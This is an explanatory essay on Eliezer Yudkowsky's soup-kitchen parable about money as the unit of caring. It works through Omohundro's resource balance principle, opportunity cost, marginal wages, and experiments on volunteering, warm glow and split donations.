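# The lawyer at the soup kitchen: Yudkowsky's parable of money as the unit of caring

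## The two posts and the claim that money measures caring

The lawyer at the soup kitchen is a parable about charity that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on human reasoning and artificial intelligence, told in 2009 on LessWrong, a group blog about thinking and deciding well. A lawyer who wants to help the hungry spends an hour ladling soup, but could have worked an extra hour at the office and paid someone else to work five hours in the kitchen. The puzzle is older than his post (he calls it a very old one in economics), but his version has circulated ever since among readers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of helping that do the most good for the resources spent.

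In *Money: The Unit of Caring*, Yudkowsky (2009) tells the parable in a single sentence and spends much of the post on why people resist its moral. Paying hurts, he writes, because people can see their bank balance drop but can't see how many hours they have left to live. So they offer a cause they think worthwhile an afternoon, some canned goods or a five-year-old laptop, but not money. He points out that hardly anyone raises cattle to avoid the pain of buying beef, though a commenter objected that quite a lot of people do grow their own onions. In Yudkowsky's view, the way to get something done is to use money to employ full-time specialists.

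Yudkowsky allows exceptions. A lawyer who gives the kitchen a solid block of legal work is giving what clients pay for, and someone who cannot find enough paid work may do best to give time directly. Serving soup is also fine if it keeps the lawyer motivated, provided he also donates some of what he earns at the office. But Yudkowsky concludes that a person who is never willing to spend any money on a cause does not care about it.

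Yudkowsky posted the parable on 31 March 2009 and its sequel, *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately*, the next morning, according to the dates on GreaterWrong, an alternative reading site for LessWrong. Utilons are his unit for good outcomes, as judged by the values of whoever is choosing. Fuzzies are the warm feelings people get from believing they have done good. Writing as if advising a new billionaire, he concludes in the sequel that givers who buy fuzzies, status and utilons separately get more of each than those who expect one gift to supply all three.

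Both posts belong to a series called *The Craft and the Community*, about how people who value clear reasoning might work together and get things done. Other posts in the series that week include *Church vs. Taskforce* and *Can Humanism Match Religion's Output?*, so Yudkowsky was concerned with more than soup kitchens. He also had a stake in the answer, because he worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research nonprofit that relied on donations. One reader complained that he was moralising with an ulterior motive. Yudkowsky replied that he saw nothing wrong with an ulterior motive that was open. He added that anyone who distrusted him could give to the Methuselah Foundation or the Foresight Institute, but should not expect to get away with giving only time.

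The original version of *Money* has a scolding tone. The later book version is slightly milder because it omits one clause, the remark that donating office hours "is how grownups really get things done", but it keeps "This is what grownups do" and "grownup efficiency".

### From heart and lungs to a common currency

The argument behind the title starts from a "folk theorem" that Yudkowsky credits to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who sat on the Singularity Institute's advisory board. A folk theorem is a result that people in a field accept without pointing to one standard proof. According to this one, moving a unit of resource from one task to another inside an approximately rational agent that can modify itself should never raise expected utility, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The agent would already have made any move that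 did.

Omohundro calls this the resource balance principle. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, asked his audience to imagine designing a human body and dividing its space between a heart and lungs. If a little more space would do more good in the heart than in the lungs, the designer should shift space from the lungs to the heart until extra space would help equally in either. He applied the same reasoning to computer memory and processors, the length of words, and the subgroups of a group. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, later wrote that the next unit of a resource should add the same amount to expected utility whichever subsystem gets it. Economists teach much the same rule for shoppers, and Omohundro acknowledged that he was generalising known results.

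Omohundro argued that agents would obey it because disobedience wastes resources. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles, burning fuel. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to find and remove such loops, and Omohundro argued that repeated self-repair pushes any such system towards the rational agent of economics textbooks. People cannot rewrite themselves this way, and he told the same audience that the textbook agent is "not a very good model for human behavior" but would describe AIs much better.

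Yudkowsky argues that if no shift between tasks can help, there must be some common currency of expected utilons in which the agent could value everything worth doing. In our society, he continues, that currency is money, and money measures how much society cares about something. He then applies this measure to the individual reader. If you would spend $5 on a burrito, you care less about anything you wouldn't spend $5 on than you do about the burrito.

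### One budget, then two

The first of those steps is sound for one agent with one budget, and a small example shows why. Ruth has four $20 notes to spend this month, on dinners out or on an animal shelter. Each further note does less for her than the one before, on her own values:

| Utilons to Ruth from | First $20 | Second $20 | Third $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinners out | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Animal shelter | 9 | 6 | 2 |

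Her best plan is to spend two notes on each, which gives her 31 utilons. Moving a note from dinners to the shelter would lose 6 utilons and gain 2, and moving one the other way would lose 6 and gain 3. The second $20 note is worth 6 utilons to Ruth on either use, so she has a single exchange rate between dollars and everything she values. The burrito test therefore works for her. If she now turns down a $20 museum ticket, the ticket must be worth no more than 6 utilons to her.

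More generally, suppose money can be divided finely, and let u₁(x₁) and u₂(x₂) be the utilons from spending x₁ and x₂ dollars on two uses, with diminishing returns. If she spends something on both, the best split satisfies u₁′(x₁) = u₂′(x₂) = λ, where the prime marks the gain from one more dollar and λ is what an extra dollar is worth to her. If the best split gives nothing to one use, even the first dollar spent there would add λ utilons or less.

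Ruth's spending shows how much she values what her next dollar would buy, which can differ from how much she cares about the dogs. If a rich neighbour endowed the shelter so that another $20 would buy it nothing useful, Ruth would stop giving, but she might still love the dogs as much as ever. One of the sharper comments under the post makes this point about Yudkowsky's own example, the person who hesitates to spend anything on a partner but happily pays $1,000 for a flat-screen television. The commenter answered that the purchase shows only that the buyer prefers the television to anything else $1,000 could have bought for the partner, not how much the buyer values the partner relative to the television. The burrito test compares purchases, but Yudkowsky's wording shifts to comparing the people and causes behind them.

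Now add Sam, who has one $20 note and needs it for groceries. Suppose the groceries are worth 40 utilons to him and the first $20 to the shelter is worth 9, as it is to Ruth. He buys the groceries. Measured in dollars, Ruth cares about the shelter $40 worth and Sam not at all, even though we assumed they value a first gift to it equally. Their giving differs because a dollar is worth a different amount to each of them. Even "equally" is loose here, since each person's utilons are based on that person's own values and Omohundro's principle gives no way to compare Ruth's scale with Sam's.

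Total spending across a society therefore gives the most weight to the wishes of whoever has the most money. Under the resource balance principle, spending would measure what a society cares about only if the society resembled a single agent, with one set of aims and some process that shifted resources until no further shift helped. Omohundro extended the principle to groups, and it suits a group with a shared purpose, such as a hospital dividing its budget among wards, but a whole society has no such purpose. Two commenters questioned the idea of society as an agent. One asked what "society" was supposed to be, and the other found it strange that a thing without intelligence could care.

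Yudkowsky partly agrees with them. Right after calling money the measure of society's caring, he jokingly reminds readers that they never thought society was "intelligent, benevolent, and sane". But then he can't derive his claim from Omohundro's principle, which covers only approximately rational agents, because he has just said that society isn't one. He is left with the simpler observation that work nobody pays for mostly doesn't get done, which may well be true but doesn't depend on the principle.

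Near the end of the post, Yudkowsky qualifies the claim. "To a first approximation", he writes, money is the unit of caring "up to a positive scalar factor", which makes it a unit of *relative* caring. The scalar factor is a personal conversion rate. A frugal person spends less on everything, so their $5 may express as much caring as a spendthrift's $50, and only the ratios within one person's spending show what that person cares about more. He thereby concedes nearly everything that the case of Ruth and Sam calls for, since nobody can compare two people's caring by looking at their cheques without knowing both conversion rates. By writing "first approximation", he also concedes that even one person's ratios may be inaccurate. He does not qualify the sentence about society in this way, although it would need everyone's rates to be equal.

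### Separate budgets, and things without a price

Even when applied to one person, the test assumes a single budget, and commenters disputed that assumption. One had only one pair of shoes, mended with duct tape, and wouldn't replace them, but bought anything appealing at the grocery store because food felt non-optional. This person might care more about giving five dollars to a good cause than about a burrito, but would still buy the burrito if it were the only dinner available.

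The reply was that economists call this mental accounting, which leads people to cross town to save $10 on a $30 shirt but not on a $500 laptop. The commenter disagreed, pointing out that the splurging was limited to food, even among similarly priced purchases. Yudkowsky's test handles part of the example correctly, because a burrito really is worth more to a hungry person with no other dinner than it would be at noon with leftovers in the fridge. The duct-taped shoes are a harder case. If people keep a food budget and a charity budget and never move money between them, a dollar has a different worth in each, and an observer who compares a burrito with a donation learns about the budgets. It may be fair to call that a bias, but anyone who does so concedes that actual spending is a poor guide to what people care about.

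So it matters whether Yudkowsky was describing people or correcting them. One reader asked whether money *is* the unit of caring or *should* be. Another suggested that he meant "actually caring", in the sense of getting results rather than wanting to feel good. That fits Yudkowsky's reply to a commenter who thought that donors mostly want to display their good character. He said he was addressing people who care at least a little about real effects, and trying to draw them away from a charitable world built mostly around pleasant feelings. The burrito test works well as advice, because it prompts people who would pay for the burrito but not for the cause to ask whether they endorse that choice. It is a much weaker way to judge how much other people care.

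A deeper objection, which better budgeting does not remove, is that some things people value are never for sale. One commenter gave the example of integrity, which people can sell but never buy, and have already lost if they seriously consider an offer for it. Another commenter knew what a tomato or a computer was worth to them from long practice buying such things, but had no idea how much money would make up for losing a few friends or some status. Friendship is hard to price at all, because paying a friend to turn up makes their company a job.

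Several people defended the post on this point. One suggested that people can compare two goods that seem beyond comparison by imagining having to choose between them. Another observed that people spend money on friendship and status all the time, through club memberships, good clothes and evenings in bars, and said they would spend thousands of dollars on a best friend's cancer treatment, but not tens of thousands. When it was remarked that plenty of people leave lucrative careers for satisfying ones, someone replied that the lost salary is the price of the satisfaction.

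That last reply gives only a minimum, as another commenter noticed. Someone who gives up $50,000 a year for work they love values it at $50,000 or more, and if no salary would tempt them back, there is no ratio to calculate. The forced choice between a friend and a principle may show that both have a place on one scale of utilons, but no dollars change hands, so it supports the idea of a common currency and leaves open whether that currency is money. Money can stand in for utilons only when comparing things that a little more money would get you. Soup kitchen labour is one of those things, so the parable can still hold even if the title's claim is seriously weakened.

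A recent LessWrong essay, *Money is the debt society owes you* (Halberstadt, 2026), starts from a different idea of what money is. It compares a factory owner who gives away all his output with one who sells it and never spends the proceeds. Halberstadt argues that, some accounting aside, the two have done the same thing, since each has handed over goods and taken nothing back. On this view, a bank balance records what its owner has supplied to others and not yet reclaimed, and spending calls in the debt. If that is right, Yudkowsky's closing line needs qualifying. A miser who never spends a cent may care about nobody, but has still left goods and labour for other people to use. The miser has not directed any of it to the soup kitchen, as a donor does by passing the claim on.

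People with no money are the plainest counterexample. One commenter compared slaves who risk their lives in a revolt with a wealthy owner who frees one slave every twenty years and hardly notices the loss, and called it ridiculous to conclude that the owner cares more. Another, out of work after a breakdown, asked how anyone was supposed to keep up their self-esteem if an empty account meant that society had judged them worthless. The reply was that society distributes money badly, so the distribution does not match what is valuable. The reply is kind and probably true, but it contradicts the claim that money measures what society cares about.

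Yudkowsky's exception for the underemployed points to a better answer. The slaves have time and strength, and they spend both. An agent with two resources has two exchange rates, one for dollars and one for hours. A wage links the two only for someone who, like the lawyer in the parable, can sell another hour when they choose. If someone has no buyer for their hours, the hours they give away are the best evidence of how much they care.

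## Why an hour's pay can do more than an hour's help

Economists were telling versions of the parable before Yudkowsky borrowed it. Trevor Knox (1999), in *The volunteer's folly and socio-economic man*, used volunteering to discuss altruism, rationality and community a decade before the LessWrong post. In 2006 the economist Tim Harford told a similar story about a Dutch banker in the online magazine Slate. The banker could pay for plenty of soup-kitchen cooks and servers with a couple of hours' salary, Harford wrote, but would miss the pleasure of ladling out the stew himself. Harford was mainly interested in motives. He treated whatever people don't give away as selfish, and by that measure even the Dutch, the most generous people in his figures once he counted volunteering, were 95 percent selfish. He argued that people who really wanted to do good would "volunteer less, work overtime,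 and give more".

Arnold Kling, writing on the economics site Econlib (2011), responded to David French, who had recommended serving in soup kitchens and donating canned goods but warned readers to be humble because they wouldn't make much difference to anyone. Kling answered that serving soup probably isn't their comparative advantage. He said they should work extra hours and give the money to the hungry, who could then buy soup from paid staff if soup was what they most needed. He asked his readers who was right and what departures from rationality their answers assumed.

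### What the lawyer gives up

Kling's answer relies on opportunity cost and comparative advantage. The opportunity cost of using time or money one way is the value of the best alternative you give up. You have a comparative advantage in a task if you can do it at a lower opportunity cost than someone else, even if you are no better at it. David Ricardo, whose law Yudkowsky cites, worked this out for trade between countries in 1817, but it applies just as well to housework. *Things I Wish They’d Taught Me When I Was Younger* gives the example of a lawyer who benefits from hiring a cleaner, even if the lawyer is better at cleaning, because an hour spent mopping is an hour not spent on legal work.

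Suppose the lawyer takes home $100 for an extra hour of work and can fill 60 bowls of soup an hour. Maria, whom the kitchen can hire for $20 an hour, fills 40. Each bowl the lawyer fills costs him $1.67 in lost pay. Each bowl Maria fills costs her 50 cents, if she could also earn $20 an hour elsewhere. So Maria has the comparative advantage in filling bowls, even though she is slower. If the lawyer stays at the office and sends the kitchen his $100, it can hire Maria for five hours and she can fill 200 bowls instead of the lawyer's 60.

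To put this generally, let d be the extra take-home pay that the lawyer earns in an hour and donates, c the cost to the kitchen of an hour of paid help, and r the volunteer's hourly output as a multiple of a paid worker's. The donation buys d/c hours of paid work, and the volunteer supplies the equivalent of r hours. Donating does more good when

d/c > r

or, multiplying both sides by c, when d > rc. In other words, the gift has to be larger than what the kitchen would pay to replace the volunteer. With d at $100, c at $20 and an ordinary volunteer who works as well as Maria (r = 1), the donation wins by five hours to one, as in Yudkowsky's version.

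r may well be below 1, because newcomers need someone to show them where things are. r also depends on which jobs the kitchen has trouble filling. One of Kling's commenters had a friend who volunteered at a soup kitchen where the manager found plenty of people to serve the food but few or none to prepare it or clean up. One more server there adds almost nothing, while someone willing to scrub pots may add a full hour's work.

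Some of the benefits of turning up in person should also count towards r. The science magazine Discover (2006), in a reply to Harford, suggested that the people eating might be happy to see professionals among the helpers. The banker might also be moved to fund a political campaign that did far more for the poor. Both are possible, but on the figures above, the banker's presence would have to be worth another four hours of paid work to make up the difference. The campaign is harder to dismiss, although that benefit would also come from giving money.

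### From $100 to $12.50

All this assumes that the lawyer can sell another hour at $100. In *The Impact you can (and can’t) Make in an Hour*, posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Ruthie (2014) argued that comparisons of this kind usually use average hourly pay when they should use pay for the marginal hour. That is one more hour on top of those a person already works, and it may pay much less.

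A teacher who earns $40,000 for a 40-week school year makes $1,000 a week. Working harder during term doesn't raise the teacher's pay, since schools usually pay by seniority. In the 12 weeks of summer, the teacher might find a job at $10 an hour, or $400 a week. Valuing a week of summer volunteering at the teacher's normal salary would therefore overstate the lost income by a factor of two and a half. A commenter pointed out that people with good degrees can earn $40 an hour as private tutors. Ruthie agreed that some teachers could, but had known no students with tutors back home in Kansas, and added that if every teacher could get such work, none would take jobs in food service.

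Ruthie then considered someone who earns an average of $100 an hour and is thinking of volunteering. The marginal hour might pay only half the average, the person might donate only half of any extra pay, and only half of the volunteering might come out of working time, with the rest coming out of leisure. Each of these assumptions halves the donation that charity loses per hour of volunteering. The last column converts the loss into kitchen hours at $20 an hour.

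| Assumption added | Donation lost per hour volunteered | Paid kitchen hours it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| None: average pay, all donated | $100 | 5 |
| Marginal hour pays half the average | $50 | 2.5 |
| Half of the extra pay donated | $25 | 1.25 |
| Half of the time taken from work | $12.50 | 0.625 |

In the bottom row, the lost donation would not pay for even one hour of kitchen help, so a volunteer who works as well as Maria does more good by turning up. But the result changes only at the final step, and it is sensitive to the numbers. With average pay at $100 an hour and kitchen help at $20, donating does more good whenever the three fractions multiply to more than a fifth. If each fraction is a half, the product is an eighth, and volunteering does more good. If each were 60 percent, the product would be just over a fifth, and the lawyer would do more good by working the hour and donating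 the pay.

People argued most about the pay assumption. Ruthie guessed that a tech worker's marginal hour is worth between a quarter and a half of the average one, because raises are small and long hours help mainly by improving the odds of promotion. Someone who earns a senior salary of $150,000 for 40 hours a week would have to earn at least $300,000 for 80 hours for the extra time to pay as well, and few do. A commenter who was a junior doctor disagreed. Hospitals paid the doctor $25 an hour during the week, one and a half times that for overtime and about three times that for covering shifts, partly because they want the doctor on duty at night to know the patients already. The doctor suspected that banks, consultancies and some software firms have similar reasons to value extra hours from the same person.

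At triple pay, an hour of the doctor's time brings in $75, enough to pay for almost four hours of kitchen work. But if the doctor donates half of that pay and takes half of the volunteering time from leisure, each hour of volunteering reduces donations by only $18.75, slightly less than the kitchen's hourly wage. On the same assumptions, a lawyer who earns $100 an hour and gets time and a half would donate $37.50 less, so donating would still do more than volunteering. Generous overtime can therefore make the parable hold for people whose ordinary pay is already high, but may not for others. Another commenter doubted that the people Ruthie was criticising had meant average pay. Yudkowsky, at least, wrote of "an extra hour", so his arithmetic is right for any lawyer who can sell one at five times the kitchen's wage.

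### What people would give and what they could give

The lawyer's job determines whether his marginal wage is low, but he chooses what share to donate and, within limits, how much leisure to give up. Ruthie partly accepts this, granting that someone who would take a week off work to do good ought to be willing to work another week and give away all the pay. But people who normally donate 10 percent of their income will probably donate 10 percent of that week's pay too. If the share donated in the table is a tenth instead of a half, the lost donation drops to $2.50.

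Which figure to use depends on who is deciding. A kitchen manager deciding whether to ask volunteers for cheques instead of their time needs to predict what they would really do. The lawyer planning his own Saturday can work the hour and send the money. Even at half his average pay, he would send the kitchen $50, enough for two and a half hours of help. It would be odd for him to serve soup on the grounds that he would otherwise keep the money, since he decides whether to keep it.

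Volunteering is less odd if the lawyer knows from experience that he rarely donates the money he means to give. One of Kling's commenters thought the odds of donating any extra earnings were "pretty small indeed", and expected to be more generous when not working so hard, because hard work makes people feel they deserve to keep the proceeds. A LessWrong reader went further, claiming from direct experience that most charities encourage volunteering only because volunteers go on to give more money. Neither commenter offered figures, but if the second is right, an hour in the kitchen could increase the lawyer's donations.

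Tiredness is a different problem, because people can't decide to have more stamina. By Saturday the lawyer may be too tired to draft a contract but still able to hand out bread. A commenter on Kling's post suggested that if kitchen work tires people half as fast as a second job does, one hour of the job should be compared with two hours in the kitchen. At $100 an hour, donating is still better, because an hour's pay buys five hours of kitchen help and the lawyer could give only two. Donating is slightly better at $50 an hour and worse below $40.

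Ruthie's advice was to budget time rather than price each hour, for example with 50 hours a week for work, 10 for altruistic projects and the rest for whatever one likes. A kitchen shift that comes out of free time then takes nothing away from charity. Someone who takes it out of the 50 working hours has to make up those hours later.

### People who can't sell another hour

Yudkowsky makes an exception for the "underemployed", but d is also zero, or close to it, for many other people who can't sell an extra hour, including plenty with good salaries. One reader of *Money* had an employer who more or less prohibited outside work, and noted that many hourly workers can't get extra shifts because their employers don't want to pay overtime. One of Kling's commenters had been an electrical engineer, an Army Ranger and a teacher, and couldn't just ask for more work in any of those jobs. Another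 LessWrong reader pointed out that a second job isn't much help to people whose free time comes in short gaps around the first.

The World Economic Forum's *Rethinking how we give to charity* (2013) suggests that people get round this by using their main skill outside their day job, such as by teaching night school or keeping someone's accounts, charging the full commercial rate and donating the fee. This could suit an accountant whose contract allows outside work, but finding a client who wants three hours of accounting can take an afternoon.

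People who can't sell an extra hour can still donate from their ordinary salary. They can provide an hour of kitchen work by giving up either an hour of leisure or $20 of spending, and it makes sense to give up whichever they would miss less. As the reader with the strict employer argued in favour of using time, someone who nominally earns $100 an hour may still be right to do a job that a plumber would do for $50, if they would otherwise spend the evening watching old episodes of *The Simpsons*. By the same reasoning, someone who would happily pay $30 to keep Saturday morning free should send the $20 instead of volunteering then.

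Even a badly paid hour can do more for a charity than a volunteered one. A LessWrong reader who had helped with many bake sales, craft fairs and charity dinners reckoned that if you took the money raised, subtracted the costs and divided by the hours worked, the volunteers would have raised more by taking second jobs at McDonald's and donating their wages. The two options can be compared directly because both produce money. Someone replied that such events also bring in new supporters, which may justify some of them.

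### When the charity needs skill

The condition also explains why Yudkowsky approves of donated legal work. If the kitchen needs a lawyer to check its lease, c is the price of a lawyer. Suppose a firm would charge the kitchen $300 for the hour, and the lawyer who does the work would take home $100 of that after overheads, the partners' share and tax. Donating his $100 would buy the kitchen only 20 minutes of legal work, while checking the lease himself gives it the whole hour.

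Yudkowsky has no patience for a single hour of legal help spread over three weeks in the gaps between other jobs. But on the figures above, the lawyer's help is worth more than his cheque as long as it provides more than a third of the value a paying client would get from it. One of Kling's commenters volunteered only for organisations that needed the commenter's special skills and generally could not afford them. This may be the most common case in which professionals should give their time.

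Wikipedia fits Yudkowsky's argument less easily, because its volunteers do the main work. One reader of his post had trouble applying the argument there at all. This reader was a volunteer press contact for Wikipedia's parent foundation, but was not speaking for it officially. The foundation had very few staff and hundreds of thousands of volunteers, and it sought many small donors rather than a few large ones to protect its editorial independence. The reader wrote that money from the very rich would be welcome, but that it would be better to have their knowledge.

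Another commenter explained that an expert can correct a Wikipedia article in five minutes between other tasks without losing pay, because no employer buys labour five minutes at a time. It makes sense to pay for servers and the people who maintain them, but little sense to hire somebody to write about an obscure subject. Several readers thought that software projects built by hobbyists work similarly. None of this makes unskilled help more valuable, and the same commenter remarked that a programmer shouldn't be making soup. Expert time is also easy to waste, and some specialists had left Wikipedia because dealing with certain editors wasn't worth the trouble.

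### Trust, and the choice of charity

A donor also has to rely on somebody else to spend the money well, so several readers preferred to give time. One said that volunteers can see how the charity uses their labour, and can leave if it betrays its stated aims. Another imagined two charities with identical appeals, one of which spends its donations on sending more appeals. The dishonest charity grows faster, so donors see its appeals more and more often. This reader suggested that an honest charity might set itself apart through independent audits or visible successes, or by accepting volunteers even where they are inefficient.

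Yudkowsky's answer to people who distrusted his own institute was "Find someone you trust enough to donate money." The arithmetic supports him, at least for well-paid donors. If only a fraction p of each donated dollar turns into useful work, donating wins when pd/c > r. With the original $100 and $20, p has to exceed only one fifth, so a lawyer who suspects the kitchen of wasting half of what it receives should still send the money if waste is his only worry. If the charity does actual harm, he should neither donate nor volunteer. Someone who takes home $25 an hour needs much more confidence in the kitchen, since p would have to exceed four fifths. For that person, working one shift could be an inexpensive way to see how the kitchen runs before giving any money.

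So far the donation has gone to the soup kitchen where the lawyer would have volunteered, but he can send money anywhere, while he can volunteer only at places that he can reach and that have a use for him. *Donate Money, Not Time or Stuff* quotes Yudkowsky's parable and argues similarly that donated goods are probably the wrong things or in the wrong place.

Harford took the point furthest. Using an argument he credits to the economist Steven Landsburg, he said that someone with $100 to give should give it all to the worthiest cause, because if that cause is the best use of the first $25, it is still the best use of the last $25. Discover objected that a gift also expresses support, so people who want to express support for several causes have a reason to split their donations. If you only want results, Harford is right as long as your gift is too small to use up the best opportunity.

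Being able to choose the charity can also reverse the result of the three halvings. The remaining $12.50 was worth less than an hour in the kitchen because it bought only five-eighths of a paid hour there. But it does more good than the hour if it goes to a charity that, on the donor's own values, does more than 1.6 times as much good per dollar as the kitchen. Ruthie seems to have thought such charities were easy to find. The post concludes that people may serve soup if they like, but shouldn't count it towards the time they set aside for altruism.

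## Buying good feelings and good results separately

Yudkowsky had already suggested bookkeeping like Ruthie's in the sequel to his parable. In *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately*, he describes finding a station wagon in a driveway with its trunk open. He looked for someone unloading it, saw nobody, and knocked and rang the bell at the house. The trunk was open by accident, and he got a thank-you.

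Yudkowsky already worked for a nonprofit, so he asked himself whether he could have used those sixty seconds better there. He argued that the errand restored his willpower far more efficiently than listening to music. He also suspected that his altruism would fade if he kept walking past other people's problems, though he had never risked testing this. Both are benefits to himself, so he calls the errand a "selfish good deed". To his surprise, calling it that didn't spoil the feeling. He warns that not everyone will react this way, but he advises anyone who does to buy fuzzies separately.

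Yudkowsky's imaginary billionaire makes three purchases. For fuzzies, he anonymously gives a $10,000 cashier's cheque to a hard-working woman who is about to drop out of state college because her husband's hours have shrunk. For status, he gives $100,000 to the most fashionable X-Prize, one of a series of competitions for technical feats, and brags about it for five years. For utilons, he coldly works out which charity does the most expected good per dollar, and funds it until the next charity on the list would make better use of the money. Yudkowsky contrasts this with writing a $10 million cheque to a breast-cancer charity. He thinks that would bring less joy than turning one person's life around face to face, give the billionaire less to talk about at parties than an X-Prize, and do far less good than the same money could do at any of a thousand neglected charities.

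Yudkowsky adds that spending on utilons should be at least, "say, 20 times" the spending on fuzzies, so fuzzies are a 5% overhead for staying altruistic. By that rule, the billionaire who writes the $10,000 cheque must also give at least $200,000 to the best charity he can find. The X-Prize money counts as neither utilons nor fuzzies, because he would otherwise spend it on a speedboat.

Readers without a fortune can get their fuzzies by holding doors open or volunteering at a soup kitchen. But if the lawyer gives up $100 of pay for an hour in the kitchen, at the same ratio he would donate $2,000, or 20 hours' pay. If he did this every week, he would donate half the pay from a 40-hour week. Yudkowsky offers no evidence for the ratio, which is best read as a guess at how small the overhead could be.

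### When a split beats a compromise

An invented example shows when the advice works. Charity A does a great deal of good but doesn't move the donor, Charity B is heart-warming but does little good, and Charities C and D each offer some of both.

| Where each dollar goes | Utilons | Fuzzies |
|---|---|---|
| All to A | 100 | 0 |
| All to B | 1 | 100 |
| 95 cents to A, 5 cents to B | 95.05 | 5 |
| All to C | 60 | 5 |
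| All to D | 97 | 6 |

The split gives the donor as many fuzzies as C and over 50% more utilons, but D gives more of both than the split. More generally, suppose a charity gives u utilons and f fuzzies per dollar. To get f fuzzies from a split, the donor has to send B a fraction f/100 of each dollar, and the split then gives 100 − 0.99f utilons per dollar. The single charity is better if u is greater than 100 − 0.99f. For C that threshold is 95.05 utilons, and it gives only 60. For D the threshold is 94.06, and it gives 97.

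So Yudkowsky's advice depends on the empirical claim that no charity like D exists. There is some reason to believe it. According to *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching* (Caviola and Greene, 2023), the best charities do hundreds of times as much good as typical ones. The paper's example is that a guide dog costs about $50,000 to train, while $100 can save someone in a poorer country from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection. When the gaps are that wide, a charity that someone picks partly for its charm will probably do much less good than the best one.

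But some donors may get fuzzies from A too. Caviola and Greene suggest that giving effectively brings a "competence glow". If knowing that A works brings a donor five fuzzies per dollar, giving the whole dollar to A produces as many fuzzies as the 95/5 split in the table, and more utilons. Giving B 5 cents of that dollar would raise the total to 9.75 fuzzies but lose 4.95 utilons, so it makes sense only for a donor who needs the extra fuzzies.

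### What people pay to give time

Economists use the term "warm glow" for the satisfaction people get from giving, apart from what the gift achieves. James Andreoni built it into a model of giving in 1989. If giving time produces more warm glow than giving money, that would explain why well-paid people volunteer at soup kitchens.

Brown, Meer and Williams tested this in *Why Do People Volunteer?* (2013), which opens with the example of a consultant who earns $100 an hour and volunteers at a soup kitchen. They recruited 414 students at Texas A&M University and had each choose a charity. The students then had 75 minutes to drag markers along lines on a screen for a few cents apiece. In the main version, they could switch at any time between earning for themselves and earning for the charity, and could also donate their own earnings at the end. The work was the same either way, and both kinds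 of gift went into one envelope, in cash.

When both rates were three cents, about three quarters of what students gave came from working directly for the charity. The experimenters then raised the students' own rate to four cents and left the charity's at three. Anyone who cared only about what the charity received should then have worked for themselves and donated the money, yet slightly more than half of the giving still took the form of work. Brown and colleagues call this a strong preference for giving time. The students did prefer giving time, but a 33% pay gap raised the share given as money from about a quarter to nearly half.

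The difference was larger when students could give in only one way. Of those who could give only time, 72% gave something, and the average gift was $5.55. Of those who could give only money, 31% gave, and the average was $1.64. Letting another group donate money throughout the session, instead of only at the end, closed little of the gap.

Warm glow may not be the whole explanation. Handing over money you have already earned can feel like a loss, while forgoing money you never earned is easier. Brown and colleagues concede that this sense of loss is very hard to distinguish from a warmer glow for time, although they doubt that it accounts for everything. Yudkowsky similarly remarks that paying hurts. If writing the cheque hurts the lawyer, he could arrange for his employer to send the overtime pay straight to the kitchen.

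A 33% gap is also much smaller than the one in the parable, where the lawyer earns five times what the kitchen pays. *The Price of Warm Glow* (Lilley and Slonim, 2013) tested larger gaps. It asked 100 students at the University of Sydney to divide money and 40 minutes of envelope-stuffing between themselves and a small charity that educates children in Uganda. Each student made 24 decisions under different wages, taxes and matching grants, then carried out one chosen at random. At the highest wage, a donated dollar was worth about 1.7 to 3 times as much to the charity as a dollar of pay given up to volunteer. The students still volunteered for 10.6 minutes on average.

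Lilley and Slonim put a price on this. Suppose a student has $15 and can fill one envelope a minute, earning 30 cents each for herself or for the charity, and cash donations get a 50% match. If she donates $5, works 30 minutes for the charity and works 10 minutes for herself, the charity gets $16.50 and she goes home with $13. If she instead works all 40 minutes for herself and donates $11, the charity gets the same amount and she goes home with $16. The first choice costs her $14 in all, and $3 of that, or 21 cents on the dollar, buys only the pleasure of giving in the way she likes.

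Half the students saw an on-screen certificate recording the money and minutes they were giving up. The other half saw one showing the total value the charity would receive. The first group wasted an average of 21 cents of each dollar they gave up, compared with 16 cents for the second. But the first group also gave up more, and the charity ended up with $17.36 instead of $15.53. Lilley and Slonim conclude that charities may be wise not to tell volunteers how little their labour is worth.

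That finding is awkward for anyone who hopes to improve the world by publicising the parable, but it is less solid than it looks. For half the students in each group, a tax on their private wages went to the charity, and most of the difference came from them. It was sensible for students who were thinking about results to cut back when the tax was already funding the charity. Where no tax money reached the charity, the totals were $16.16 and $15.11, a gap of 7% between groups of 25 people. The experiment also didn't test Yudkowsky's remedy of buying good feelings and good results separately.

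Outside the laboratory, high pay doesn't seem to put people off volunteering. Freeman (1997) found in *Working for Nothing* that American volunteers tend to be skilled people who can earn high wages, and that standard labour supply theory explains only a small part of their volunteering. Many volunteer only when somebody asks them. Freeman calls volunteering a "conscience good", something people feel obliged to do on request but would just as soon leave to others. This fits badly with the idea of shopping for fuzzies. A lawyer who agrees to a shift because a neighbour asked is avoiding the discomfort of saying no, which he couldn't do by holding a door open for a stranger instead.

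### Splitting a single gift

Caviola and Greene ran something closer to a test of Yudkowsky's remedy. They told 895 Americans online that one of them, picked at random, would have $100 to keep or give away. Each named a favourite charity, and all but a baseline group read about a deworming charity that experts rated as about 100 times more effective than a typical one. When people had to choose between the two, 82% chose their favourite. When they could also split the gift equally, 52% split it, and the average amount going to the effective charity rose 76%, from $8.23 to $14.51.

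People seem to accept the split because giving more to a favourite charity soon adds little warmth. In a later study, people who chose the split felt that giving half to their favourite charity was almost as personally meaningful as giving it everything. Yudkowsky's advice to buy fuzzies in small amounts assumes something like this, since it would be pointless if each dollar brought as much warmth as the last.

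Yudkowsky's ratio of twenty to one would send over 95% of the money to the effective charity, but people who could set the split themselves typically kept 75% for their favourite. When Caviola and Greene offered a choice between giving everything to the favourite and sending 90% to the effective charity, only 31% chose the latter. Allowing a split also reduced the share of people who gave everything to the effective charity, from 18% when they had to choose one charity to 3% when they could divide the money. Someone who is already happy to give only to effective charities may therefore do less good after hearing that they can set a little aside for a favourite.

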